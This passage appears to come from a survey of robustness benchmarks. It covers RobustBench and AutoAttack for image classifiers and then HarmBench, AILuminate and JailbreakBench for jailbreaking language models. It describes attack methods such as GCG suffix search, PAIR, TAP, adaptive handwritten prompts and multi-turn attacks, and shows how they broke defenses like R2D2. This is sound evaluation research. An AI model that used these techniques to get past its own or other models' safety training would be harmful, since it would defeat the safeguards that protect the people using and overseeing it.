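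An error of two or three points is small compared with the failures of 2018, but it matters on a leaderboard where neighboring entries are often less than a point apart. Readers can also miss the correction. *VanillaBench*, for example, uses the figures in the AutoAttack column and names the MeanSparse network, with 75.28%, as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

The second column is also incomplete, because it contains only results that have reached the maintainers. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, tested 45 defenses from the leaderboard with ensembles assembled by a program, and for 29 of them measured a lower accuracy than the best estimate known at the time. Their attack does not appear in any of the notes in the CIFAR-10 table of April 2026. Croce and colleagues had promised to replace AutoAttack if another parameter-free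 attack consistently did better with a similar amount of computation. The ensembles by Liu and colleagues seem like good candidates, as does the faster attack in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, but AutoAttack is still the standard. Replacing it would mean testing every network again or giving up the comparison between old and new entries.

### The three exclusions

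Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that behave randomly, or that run an optimization loop for every picture. They argue that such designs often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

Defenses that round their input have zero gradients almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded version unchanged. Three of AutoAttack's four components then have no direction to follow. Square Attack still works because it doesn't use gradients, but such attacks are generally weaker. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation in these cases, but it has to suit the particular defense, so it is hard to build into a fixed test.

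The rule excludes only the most obvious form of gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable networks, with no step such as image compression that would destroy the gradient. These networks have gradients everywhere, but the gradients can point in directions that don't help an attack.

Randomness makes the gradient vary, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that averaging over many draws doesn't always overcome this. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define. If a randomized classifier labels an altered picture correctly 90% of the time, an attacker who submits the picture once will probably fail, but one who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Whether the picture counts as broken depends on how many tries the threat model allows.

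Croce and Hein had built a version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses, but RobustBench doesn't use it to admit them. This probably keeps out some defenses that AutoAttack could evaluate. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, AutoAttack worked well on randomized ensembles of several networks, including some on which ordinary PGD failed.

The third rule concerns defenses that solve a small optimization problem before they classify a picture, for example by adjusting it step by step until it looks less like an adversarial example. To attack such a defense directly, an attacker has to compute the gradient through every step, which takes a great deal of computation and is sometimes impossible. Researchers usually end up designing a loss by hand for each case.

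Croce and colleagues admit that their rules may bias the leaderboard, and promise to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded designs. Until then, they prefer an accurate ranking of some defenses to an inaccurate ranking of all of them. This is sensible, but it limits what we can conclude from AutoAttack's good record on the site, since they selected the group of networks allowed there partly because standard attacks work on them.

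### The warning flag

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and colleagues, even though the network satisfied all three rules. It always gives the same answer to the same image, has no optimization loop, and has gradients that are misleading but generally not zero.

Square Attack had brought the network's accuracy more than 10 points lower than the gradient attacks had, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues therefore ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, with different random squares each time, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

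This attack is only modestly adaptive, because it repeats an existing component instead of addressing how the defense works. Tramèr and colleagues tailored their attack to the defense and reduced accuracy to 0.16%, but on a different network with the same defense. RobustBench mentions their result in a note and keeps 7.40% as the official figure. The listed network's true robust accuracy may well be much lower.

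Croce and colleagues used this clue to add an automatic warning to AutoAttack. It appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached, which is more than 20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The warning doesn't change the score, but it means that the result may be unreliable and that someone should try an adaptive attack. The maintainers also mark the entry in the table. AutoAttack has other warnings for defenses that break the three rules.

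At first, only Xiao and colleagues' network had this mark. By April 2026, Kang and colleagues' neural ODE had it too, and 31 networks, mostly older ones, were listed as "Unknown" in that column.

The MeanSparse networks have no flag, although AutoAttack overestimated their robustness by two to three points. The flag depends on Square Attack breaking images that the gradient attacks could not, and on strong networks Square Attack is usually much weaker than those attacks. If a defense weakens the gradient attacks by only a few points, Square Attack may still break almost no additional images. The flag is therefore good at detecting severe masking but poor at detecting mild masking, which can decide which network ranks first.

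### Defenses that optimize while they classify

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defenses that the third rule excludes. All nine run an iterative procedure for each picture, and three also break the second rule because they use randomness. The defenses are called adaptive because they adjust either the picture or the network each time they classify something. Most are added to an existing network, so the important comparison is with that network without the defense.

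| What the defense does | Rules broken | Reported | Re-tested | Network alone | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation in one layer | Loop | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the output of each layer | Loop | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Alters the picture to raise the loss over all classes | Loop, randomness | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alters the picture to raise the network's confidence | Loop | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
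| Alters the picture until modified copies get similar scores | Loop | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Alters the picture with the help of a jointly trained network | Loop | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Alters the picture to satisfy a detector of attacks | Loop | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Alters the picture to restore its natural structure | Loop, randomness | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
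| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | Loop, randomness | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 except for the second defense, where it was 2/255. Croce, Gowal and colleagues measured the reported figure for that defense by repeating the original test on their own copy of it.

Accuracy was lower than reported in every case. Four of the defenses made the network less robust than it was undefended, and a fifth made no difference. The last defense raised an unprotected network's accuracy from zero to 33.7%, but it needed 176 times as much computation and was still less robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

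Only some of these overestimates came from AutoAttack, because several of the original papers had used weaker tests. Where researchers did use AutoAttack, a detail of the software misled them. Mao and colleagues (2021), who designed the defense that restores a picture's natural structure, attacked the network alone and then gave the resulting pictures to the complete defense. They measured 67.79% accuracy with AutoAttack and 63.83% with a much older attack by Carlini and Wagner. AutoAttack's suite of four attacks did worse than the single older one because, by default, it returns the original picture whenever it fails to find a successful alteration. The network was already fairly robust, so most of the pictures that Mao and colleagues passed on contained no attack.

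Croce, Gowal and colleagues repeated the test with Auto-PGD and kept altered pictures even if they had narrowly failed. Accuracy was 63.9%, close to the figure from the older attack. They then attacked the complete defense, using a smooth approximation of its loop and averaging gradients over its randomness. Accuracy fell to 58.4%, below the 59.4% for the network alone.

The same default affected the neural ODE of Kang and colleagues, the first defense in the table. Its accuracy was 60.9% on pictures from AutoAttack but 52.2% on pictures from Auto-PGD, including the near misses. The version on RobustBench uses a stronger network, which scores 66.56% on its own. The combination scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of almost five points, but only 64.20% on pictures that Auto-PGD had prepared on the network alone. The maintainers corrected the entry and marked it as possibly unreliable.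 On a strict reading of the third rule, they could have refused it, since a numerical solver computes the layer's output step by step.

The flag would probably have missed the defense by Alfarra and colleagues (2022), which alters the picture to make the network more certain of the class it already predicts. This leaves the decision unchanged, so it can't improve robustness, but it makes the scores so extreme that they hardly change when the picture changes slightly. Gradient attacks and Square Attack both get little information from such scores. Croce, Gowal and colleagues used a black-box attack called RayS, which uses only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries, it reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defense.

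The most effective attack differed between defenses, although all the techniques were already known. Against the defense that compares modified copies of a picture, for instance, the attacker had to average the gradient over all the intermediate pictures in the loop. Croce, Gowal and colleagues concluded that each defense's peculiarities make the evaluation hard to standardize. Croce was also the lead designer of AutoAttack and RobustBench and had good reason to want a more general test, so this conclusion strongly supports the exclusions.

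### Ensemble everything everywhere

The second rule would have excluded "ensemble everything everywhere", a defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that attracted attention in 2024. It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds random noise to them and feeds them all into one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score the classes, and a procedure called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all the scores for that class. A class's final score is its third-highest value across the layers, so an attacker who fools only one or two layers can't decide the result.

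The defense seemed promising. It needed no adversarial training and classified ordinary pictures well. It also kept high accuracy under AutoAttack. When its designers used an attack to alter a blank image so that the network would classify it as "cat", the result looked somewhat like a cat. Robust networks often have this property, so the result suggested that the defense's gradients were meaningful.

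Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack was strong enough to be informative. They retrained the last layer of the network so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. A sound attack should have found nearly all of these examples, but this one found only 60%. They also plotted the loss around a picture and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random noise fixed.

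They then built a stronger attack in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax, replayed on the full defense | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a larger budget and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
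| Worst case of this attack and a modified Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had designed to improve on it. Zhang and colleagues think the large number of steps helped it work despite the noise. The biggest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average when generating the attack images. Images that fooled this simpler version also fooled the real defense, which showed that CrossMax had been masking the gradient. The figures come from only 100 images and vary by a few points between runs, but a 50-point drop is far too large to be due to chance.

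Its randomness alone would have kept this defense off RobustBench. If its designers had removed the noise to qualify, CrossMax would probably still have hindered the gradient attacks, and none of the three rules mentions anything like CrossMax. It is unclear whether Square Attack would then have triggered the flag.

Adaptive attacks can be wrong as well. The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* contained a bug. Each stage of the attack measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's result instead of the original picture, so the changes could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake. In the corrected version, a separate program checks the finished pictures against the original defense and data. Croce and Hein, who had attacked the defense independently with Schlarmann, joined the corrected paper.

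The episode supports using standardized software but also gives a reason not to rely on it. Many people have run and inspected AutoAttack's code, while an attack written for one defense may have no users besides its creators. Adaptive attacks need some of the same safeguards, and an independent check that an attack stays within the threat model is easy to standardize even when the attack itself is not.

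### Is the threat model realistic?

The cases so far concern attacks that were too weak. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) instead argue, in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, that AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 changes pictures so much that a simple detector can detect the altered ones, which would make the attack almost useless in practice. They also doubt that results on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures apply to larger ones.

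They used AutoAttack and five older methods to attack a CIFAR-10 network that had no adversarial training. AutoAttack succeeded on every picture. They then added a detector, which measures how strongly each spatial frequency occurs in a picture and passes the results to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector.

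By that measure, AutoAttack's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Two older attacks, DeepFool and the one by Carlini and Wagner, still succeeded on 53% and 43% of the pictures, because they search for the smallest change that works instead of using the whole permitted range. AutoAttack escaped the detector 11% of the time on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 pixels wide, and 4% of the time at 64 pixels. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with such strong attacks may hold back defenses useful in practice.

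Most of a reply can be found in Croce and colleagues' own paper. Their threat model is fully white-box, and a detector is part of the defense, so the attacker would know about it and try to fool it too. AutoAttack did not target the detector, because it was run without information about it and nothing in the threat model rewards smaller changes. The experiment therefore resembles a transfer attack from an undefended network. It shows that this detector catches AutoAttack's standard output, but not how it would perform against an adaptive attack.

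DeepFool's pictures were so hard to detect because tiny changes are enough to fool a network without adversarial training. On a robust network, any successful change has to be larger, so the older attacks' advantage would probably shrink. Lorenz and colleagues' scores also imply that the detector wrongly rejected about 8% of the unaltered pictures, assuming the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered ones.

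The objection about practical relevance is harder to answer, and Croce and colleagues largely accept it. They call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and state that a good result on RobustBench doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They did find that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tend to do better on variants of the dataset by the same measure, such as newly collected pictures of the same classes. But those pictures are just as small, and only 30 of the 186 networks are in RobustBench's table for ImageNet, which has larger ones.

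## HarmBench: fixed behaviors, fixed attacks and one judge

In early 2024, jailbreak researchers had no counterpart to AutoAttack or RobustBench. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to provide one with *HarmBench*, which includes a list of harmful requests, a program that runs 18 attacks under the same conditions, and a judge for the answers. They used it to compare 33 models, including one with their own new defense, R2D2, which seemed very resistant to the best known attack. Two months later, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), who had all helped create RobustBench, broke R2D2 on every request they tried in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*.

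### Nine incompatible tests

Mazeika and colleagues found nine ways of measuring ASR in ten earlier papers on automated jailbreaks. One paper used 40 harmful requests and had people check the answers by hand. Another used 390 requests and had a language model check them. AdvBench, a popular collection of requests, came with a simple program that searches each answer for set phrases, mainly to detect refusals. The papers also rarely compared the same attacks, so an ASR of 60% in one and 50% in another didn't show which attack was stronger.

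Researchers cut off a language model's answers after a certain number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing this minor setting could change the ASR by up to 30 percentage points when the judge searched for set phrases. A likely reason is that a short answer can end before the model gets to its refusal, and the judge then counts it as a successful attack. Earlier papers hadn't agreed on a length, much as defense papers for images had each chosen their own step size for PGD.

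### From a request to a score

HarmBench contains 510 behaviors in four groups:

- 200 standard behaviors, which are short requests similar to those in older collections;
- 100 contextual behaviors, which come with a passage of background text;
- 100 requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics;
- 110 requests that include a picture.

Mazeika and colleagues based the list of behaviors on the usage policies of four AI companies and removed requests that many people might make for good reasons. They also wanted some requests that a search engine couldn't easily answer. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching for each of 20 behaviors from several collections, and found answers for half of those from AdvBench but none of HarmBench's contextual ones.

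Researchers may use 100 of the behaviors to develop an attack or defense and must keep the other 410 for the final test. This rule prevents them from tuning their methods to the test behaviors, but it doesn't stop them from training a defense against the test attacks.

The test has three steps. First, an attack produces one or more prompts for each behavior. The model under test then answers each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and stops after at most 512 tokens. Finally, the judge decides whether each answer is harmful. For one behavior y, the score is

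ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of the attack's N prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and c is 1 if the judge considers the attack successful and 0 if not. The formula averages over prompts. If an attack writes five prompts for a request and one of them works, the ASR for that request is 20%, although a real attacker would have the answer.

HarmBench has the model always choose the most probable token, which makes the test repeatable. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that the ASR of a deployed application can differ between sessions and may not be reproducible. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and a user who gets a refusal can ask again, but HarmBench doesn't measure how much asking again helps an attacker.

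### The judge

Mazeika and colleagues had people label about 600 answers, then refined GPT-4's instructions until it mostly agreed with the labels. For the benchmark itself, they trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, to reproduce GPT-4's decisions, because OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4, which would make old and new results incomparable. Over 15 rounds, they collected the cases where the two disagreed and trained the open model on them.

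The finished judge agreed with the human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 judge from an earlier paper and 69.9% for AdvBench's phrase search. The 93.2% may be slightly too high because the same labeled answers had guided the judge's development. The phrase search classified only 28.2% of random harmless paragraphs correctly, because it counts any text without a refusal as a successful jailbreak.

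The judge counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if it does so badly, for example by writing code with errors. This rule is meant to separate a model's willingness to help from its ability. Requests for copyrighted text are the exception, because the model has to reproduce the text itself, and a program checks the answer against stored fingerprints of the original. Success rates for these requests are therefore much lower, which lowers the overall figures.

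An attack is not allowed to use this judge while searching for a prompt, because it might find prompts that fool the judge instead of the model. Mazeika and colleagues supply a second, separately trained judge for use during the search. The two judges still share some weaknesses. Of the 41 labeled answers that the main judge got wrong, the second also got 26 wrong.

### GCG and the other attacks

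The best known attack in HarmBench is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It is a white-box attack and the closest equivalent of PGD for text. Tokens can't be adjusted by small amounts the way pixels can, so GCG can't simply follow the gradient. Instead, it adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the harmful request and uses the gradient to find promising replacements for individual tokens in the suffix. It keeps replacements that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish. On a model with 7 billion parameters, one prompt takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a powerful data center chip. Attackers can also use GCG as a transfer attack by computing a suffix on several open models and replaying it on a closed one.

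Fifteen of HarmBench's 18 attacks use text alone, and the other three alter or add pictures. Seven of the 15, including three versions of GCG, search for a suffix. Six use a second language model to write the prompts. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, revise their prompts based on the target's answers, and TAP explores several lines of revision at once. The remaining two use jailbreaks that people wrote. AutoDAN evolves them for each request, while the other attack leaves them unchanged.

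HarmBench keeps the design and settings of each attack fixed, but many of the attacks adapt to the model being tested. GCG computes a new suffix for each model, just as AutoAttack computes new changes to the images for each classifier.

Some of the attacks are also weaker than the originals. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the commercial models that some attacks use with a cheaper open one, and they acknowledge that this can make the attacks less effective. They also had to run PAP, an attack that rewrites requests to make them more persuasive, without its specially trained rewriting model, which wasn't public. It had an ASR of 2.7% on Llama 2 7B. PAP's designers had reported 92% on the same model with ten attempts per request. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this fell to 46% with one attempt. The requests and judges also differed, so it's unclear how much of the gap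 comes from the weaker version, but a reader who saw only the 2.7% would badly underestimate the risk from PAP.

### Eighteen attacks on 33 models

The first comparison covered 24 open and 9 closed models. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of them. Mazeika and colleagues found that no attack worked on every model and no defense worked against every attack. AutoDAN had an attack success rate (ASR) of 75.0% on Zephyr 7B, an open model whose developers had trained it to be helpful but had not trained it to avoid harmful answers. Its ASR was 0.5% on Llama 2 7B, which Meta had given extensive safety training. GCG had the highest average ASR, at 54.3%, and reached 32.5% on Llama 2 7B.

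Larger models weren't more robust than smaller ones from the same family. For example, GCG's ASR was 32.5%, 30.0% and 37.5% on the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. Differences between families were much larger, which suggests that training matters more than size.

Claude 2, a closed model, seemed to be an exception to the finding about defenses, since every text attack on it succeeded less than 5% of the time. But Anthropic's service also filtered requests and answers, and Mazeika and colleagues couldn't turn the filters off or run any white-box attacks. The low success rates might have come from the model's own robustness, the filters or the limited choice of attacks.

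### R2D2: training against GCG

R2D2 applies the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues to language models. GCG attacks the model during training, and the model learns to refuse the resulting prompts. Running GCG from the start takes 20 minutes per prompt, which is far too long to repeat every time, so Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. Before each update of the model, they took eight of them and improved each with five steps of GCG. After every 50 updates, they restarted a fifth of the pool so that the prompts didn't become too similar.

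Each update reduces the sum of three losses. Two of them concern the attack prompt x:

L(away) = −log(1 − p(t | x))

L(toward) = −log p(r | x)

Here t is the agreeing answer GCG targets, r is a standard refusal, and p is the probability the model assigns to each. The first loss makes the agreeing answer less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third is computed on ordinary conversations and keeps the model useful. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 chips. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the finished model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without the defense.

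Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG had an ASR of 5.9% against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B, previously the most resistant models. The figures below come from their full results table, which differs slightly. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it has the same base model and similar training, but no R2D2.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
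|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

The last three attacks use a second language model to write prompts in ordinary language, which look nothing like a GCG suffix. R2D2 lowered GCG's success rate by 64 points but TAP's by less than 6. On the 200 standard behaviors, R2D2 complied with 1.0% of requests when asked directly, none under GCG and 76.5% under TAP.

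Mazeika and colleagues noticed the weakness and suggested that training against several kinds of attack might be necessary. The table supports their suggestion, since R2D2 had learned much more about one family of attacks than about refusing harmful requests in general.

### What the average hides

Even so, Mazeika and colleagues rank R2D2 third among the open models, behind Llama 2 7B and 13B, though the averages in their full table would place it fourth, behind Llama 2 70B as well. They rank models by average ASR over all attacks, whereas AutoAttack uses worst-case scoring.

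The table below gives averages computed from the published results for the 15 text attacks, along with the ASR of the strongest single attack on each model.

| Model | All 15 attacks | 7 suffix attacks | 8 other attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 8.8% | 11.3% | 6.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 13.8% | 4.6% | 32.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 10.9% | 14.4% | 7.9% | 37.5% |
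| R2D2 | 19.2% | 2.7% | 33.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 35.4% | 33.8% | 36.9% | 59.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | 62.1% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 75.0% |

R2D2 looks far more robust than Qwen 7B, an ordinary open model of the same size, when attack success rates are averaged across the suite. But the strongest attack on R2D2 succeeded slightly more often than the strongest one on Qwen. Nearly all of R2D2's advantage comes from the suffix attacks, which make up almost half the suite and resemble the attack used in its training. If the suite had contained one suffix attack instead of seven, R2D2's average would have been about 30% or more. Carlini had made the same objection to averaging over attacks in DEEPSEC five years earlier.

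An average is a reasonable way to rank attacks, because an attacker may not know which model they will face, but a poor way to rank defenses, because the attacker chooses the attack. The last column comes closer to what an attacker could achieve, but it can still understate the worst case, which the published table doesn't include. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) did use worst-case scoring for six automated attacks on 240 HarmBench behaviors.

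HarmBench thus contained clear evidence of R2D2's weakness, which readers could find by looking beyond the ranking. A fixed suite with varied attacks can expose a defense tuned to one of them, as long as an average score doesn't hide the failure.

### The re-test of R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues left filters and other external safeguards out of their comparison because testing these properly requires an adaptive attack designed for each one. They argued that a "pre-existing battery of attacks" could more easily establish the robustness of defenses built into the model itself. R2D2 is one of these built-in defenses, so re-testing it also tested their argument.

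Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with 50 requests from AdvBench. They used GPT-4 as the judge and counted only answers that received the top score on a ten-point scale. Their attacks combine a handwritten prompt with an automated search that needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. The search takes up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts per request, although it rarely needs more than one restart.

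The attack that had worked on other models, including on all 50 requests for Llama 2, mostly failed on R2D2. Its prompt alone succeeded on 8% of the requests, and the complete attack on 12%. A different prompt, written with what R2D2 had learned to refuse during training in mind, succeeded on 90% of the requests without any search and on 100% with it.

R2D2's robustness depended almost entirely on which prompt the attacker used. Someone who ran only the first version would have reported an ASR of 12%, even though the same method had achieved 100% elsewhere. The second prompt was less effective on Llama 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that no single approach worked well enough on all their targets, so they customized the attack for each model, though not for each request.

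HarmBench's figures were also much too low for models other than R2D2. The next table compares the strongest attack in HarmBench with the re-test.

| Model | HarmBench, all text behaviors | HarmBench, standard behaviors | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.5% | 36.0% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 60.8% | 76.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.5% | 81.9% | 96% |
| Claude 2 | 4.8% | 2.0% | 100% |

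Andriushchenko and colleagues compare their results with the first column and state that the requests and judges differ. The second column is the fairer comparison, since the standard behaviors resemble AdvBench's and include no copyrighted text. Against that column, the improvement looks smaller for R2D2 and GPT-4 Turbo but just as large for Llama 2 and Claude 2. A different judge could hardly explain a gap of 60 points or more, although the GPT-4 judge did make mistakes. On Claude 2.1, a later version, the attack reached 100% only with 100 restarts, and Andriushchenko and colleagues checked by hand and found that several of those successes weren't real.

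They conclude that even a large suite of "static" attacks can greatly overestimate robustness, and they recommend testing with both static and adaptive ones. GCG and TAP adjust to each target automatically, so "static" doesn't quite describe them. But a person here looked at how R2D2 had been trained and tried something else, which neither attack can do.

The re-test supports Tramèr and colleagues' claim that no fixed tool can replace an adaptive attack, even for defenses that are part of the model. If HarmBench's maintainers had added both prompts and used worst-case scoring, the suite would have broken Llama 2 and R2D2 without further human effort, which is a good argument for updating a suite regularly. But somebody had to study R2D2 before anyone knew which attack to add, and the next defense may need a different one.

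### HarmBench in 2025 and 2026

HarmBench remains in wide use. In a February 2026 review of the literature on automated attacks, Srivastava and colleagues name it as one of five benchmarks that researchers refer to. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, lists it among the most widely used safety benchmarks but criticizes it for testing only one message at a time. A real attacker can continue the conversation after a refusal.

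In 2026, Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies with about 30,000 single messages and more than 1,400 conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the two tests ranked the models differently. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% in conversations for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The gap between the two rates was at least 15 percentage points for eight of the models.

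The difference sometimes went the other way. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high ASR with single messages but the lowest of the 15 models in conversations, at about 8%. That doesn't make it the safest, because an attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after one message. Its worst-case ASR is therefore at least as high as the higher of the two figures. Testing only with conversations is no more reliable than testing only with single messages.

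Help Net Security also reports that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had an ASR of 88% in conversations, the highest in the study, but that this fell by more than 40 points when its reasoning mode was on. A leaderboard that lists a model without its settings could therefore be wrong for many of the model's users. Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are inadequate, but even without its figures, a HarmBench result gives no assurance about longer exchanges, because HarmBench's threat model allows only one message.

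### AILuminate: hidden attacks and lost safety

HarmBench's attacks are public, which allowed its creators to train R2D2 against one of them. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities known for its tests of computing speed, chose to keep its attacks secret. Its existing safety benchmark, AILuminate, measures how often a model gives harmful answers without any jailbreak. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, October 2025) added a jailbreak benchmark as draft version 0.5.

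The draft test starts with 1,200 requests from AILuminate's public practice set, in 12 categories such as hate, privacy and violent crime. Each model first answers them unchanged. A program then rewrites every request with every attack, or "tactic", and the model answers again. The same judge labels both sets of answers. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe answers without attack − safe answers under attack

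On average, the 39 text models in the first test gave safe answers to 79.89% of the original requests and 60.07% of the rewritten ones, a gap of about 20 points. Every model did worse under attack, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade. In a smaller test of five models that also accept pictures, the rate of safe answers fell from 83.25% to 57.98%.

The gap measures how much safety a model loses under attack, not how safe it is. Requests for sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, at 6.41 points, but also the lowest share of safe answers under attack, at 52.87%. The models had answered many of these requests without a jailbreak, so there were fewer safe answers for the attacks to change. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the share of safe answers with and without attacks alongside the gap.

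They keep the attacks secret so that the benchmark doesn't help attackers or let developers prepare for it, and they don't name the papers they took the attacks from. They share the results privately with the owners of the tested models, and the draft lists them without the models' names. The requests are still public, but version 1.0 is to use hidden ones. MLCommons planned to release that version, with a public leaderboard, in the first quarter of 2026, but its website still listed the draft in June 2026.

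AILuminate's attacks are secret, so outsiders can't check them for errors. Carlini found the faulty attack in DEEPSEC, and Fort found the error in the attack on his defense, because they could check the attacks themselves. Outsiders know only that the attacks in AILuminate's draft either insert the request into a prepared text or put it into another form, such as a different language. The suite has no attacks that search for the best prompt, such as GCG, so it is more rigid than HarmBench, in which many attacks adjust to the target.

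Goel and colleagues also average over attacks, giving every tactic equal weight, although the two strongest had a large effect and the weakest, number 19, had almost none. They acknowledge that the weak tactics make the overall effect look smaller and that an attacker needs to succeed only once. MLCommons records the result of every tactic on every request, so it could easily switch to worst-case scoring.

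But the judge's errors would make such a score useless. In a test on 921 labeled items, the judge missed 17.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. If a model never gave a harmful answer and the judge made its mistakes independently for 19 tactics, it would still wrongly flag at least one answer for 99.9% of the requests. Worst-case scoring works for images because the correct label is known, but with this judge it would mostly count the judge's mistakes.

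These errors also cast doubt on the gap itself. If the judge wrongly flags 29.7% of harmless answers, even a perfectly safe model can't score above 70.3%. The average score without attacks was 79.89%, so the judge must make fewer such mistakes on ordinary answers. Goel and colleagues measured its error rates on attacks. If the same rates held for the 39 models under attack, the true share s of safe answers would follow from

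0.703 · s + 0.171 · (1 − s) = 0.6007

which gives about 81%, not 60%. The labeled items may not be typical of the models' answers, so 81% isn't a reliable estimate either. But using the same judge for both measurements doesn't make them comparable if it makes more mistakes on one of them. Some of the 20 points may reflect the judge's difficulty with attack prompts rather than the models' loss of safety. Goel and colleagues consider the judge good enough to detect differences between models in a draft, but not accurate enough for version 1.0.

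## JailbreakBench: a leaderboard that leaves the attack open

HarmBench supplies fixed attacks but leaves out filters and other safeguards around a model, because each needs an attack designed for it. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) covers such safeguards and lets researchers submit any attack they like instead of supplying a fixed set. It provides a list of harmful requests, a judge, ready-made versions of five defenses, and a public leaderboard.

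JailbreakBench grew out of RobustBench. Five of its twelve creators had worked on RobustBench, including Croce and Andriushchenko, and its website runs on RobustBench's code. Both projects aim to make results comparable and to keep a public record of the best methods. But RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every network, and JailbreakBench has no equivalent, because Chao and colleagues expect attacks to differ from one defense to the next and decided not to standardize them. Tramèr, who had argued in 2020 that no automated tool can comprehensively evaluate a defense, is also one of JailbreakBench's creators.

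### Fixed requests and settings

JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, such as fraud, malware and disinformation. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of them and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and an earlier competition combined. They made sure no request appears twice and a model could fulfil each one in text, which isn't true of many older collections.

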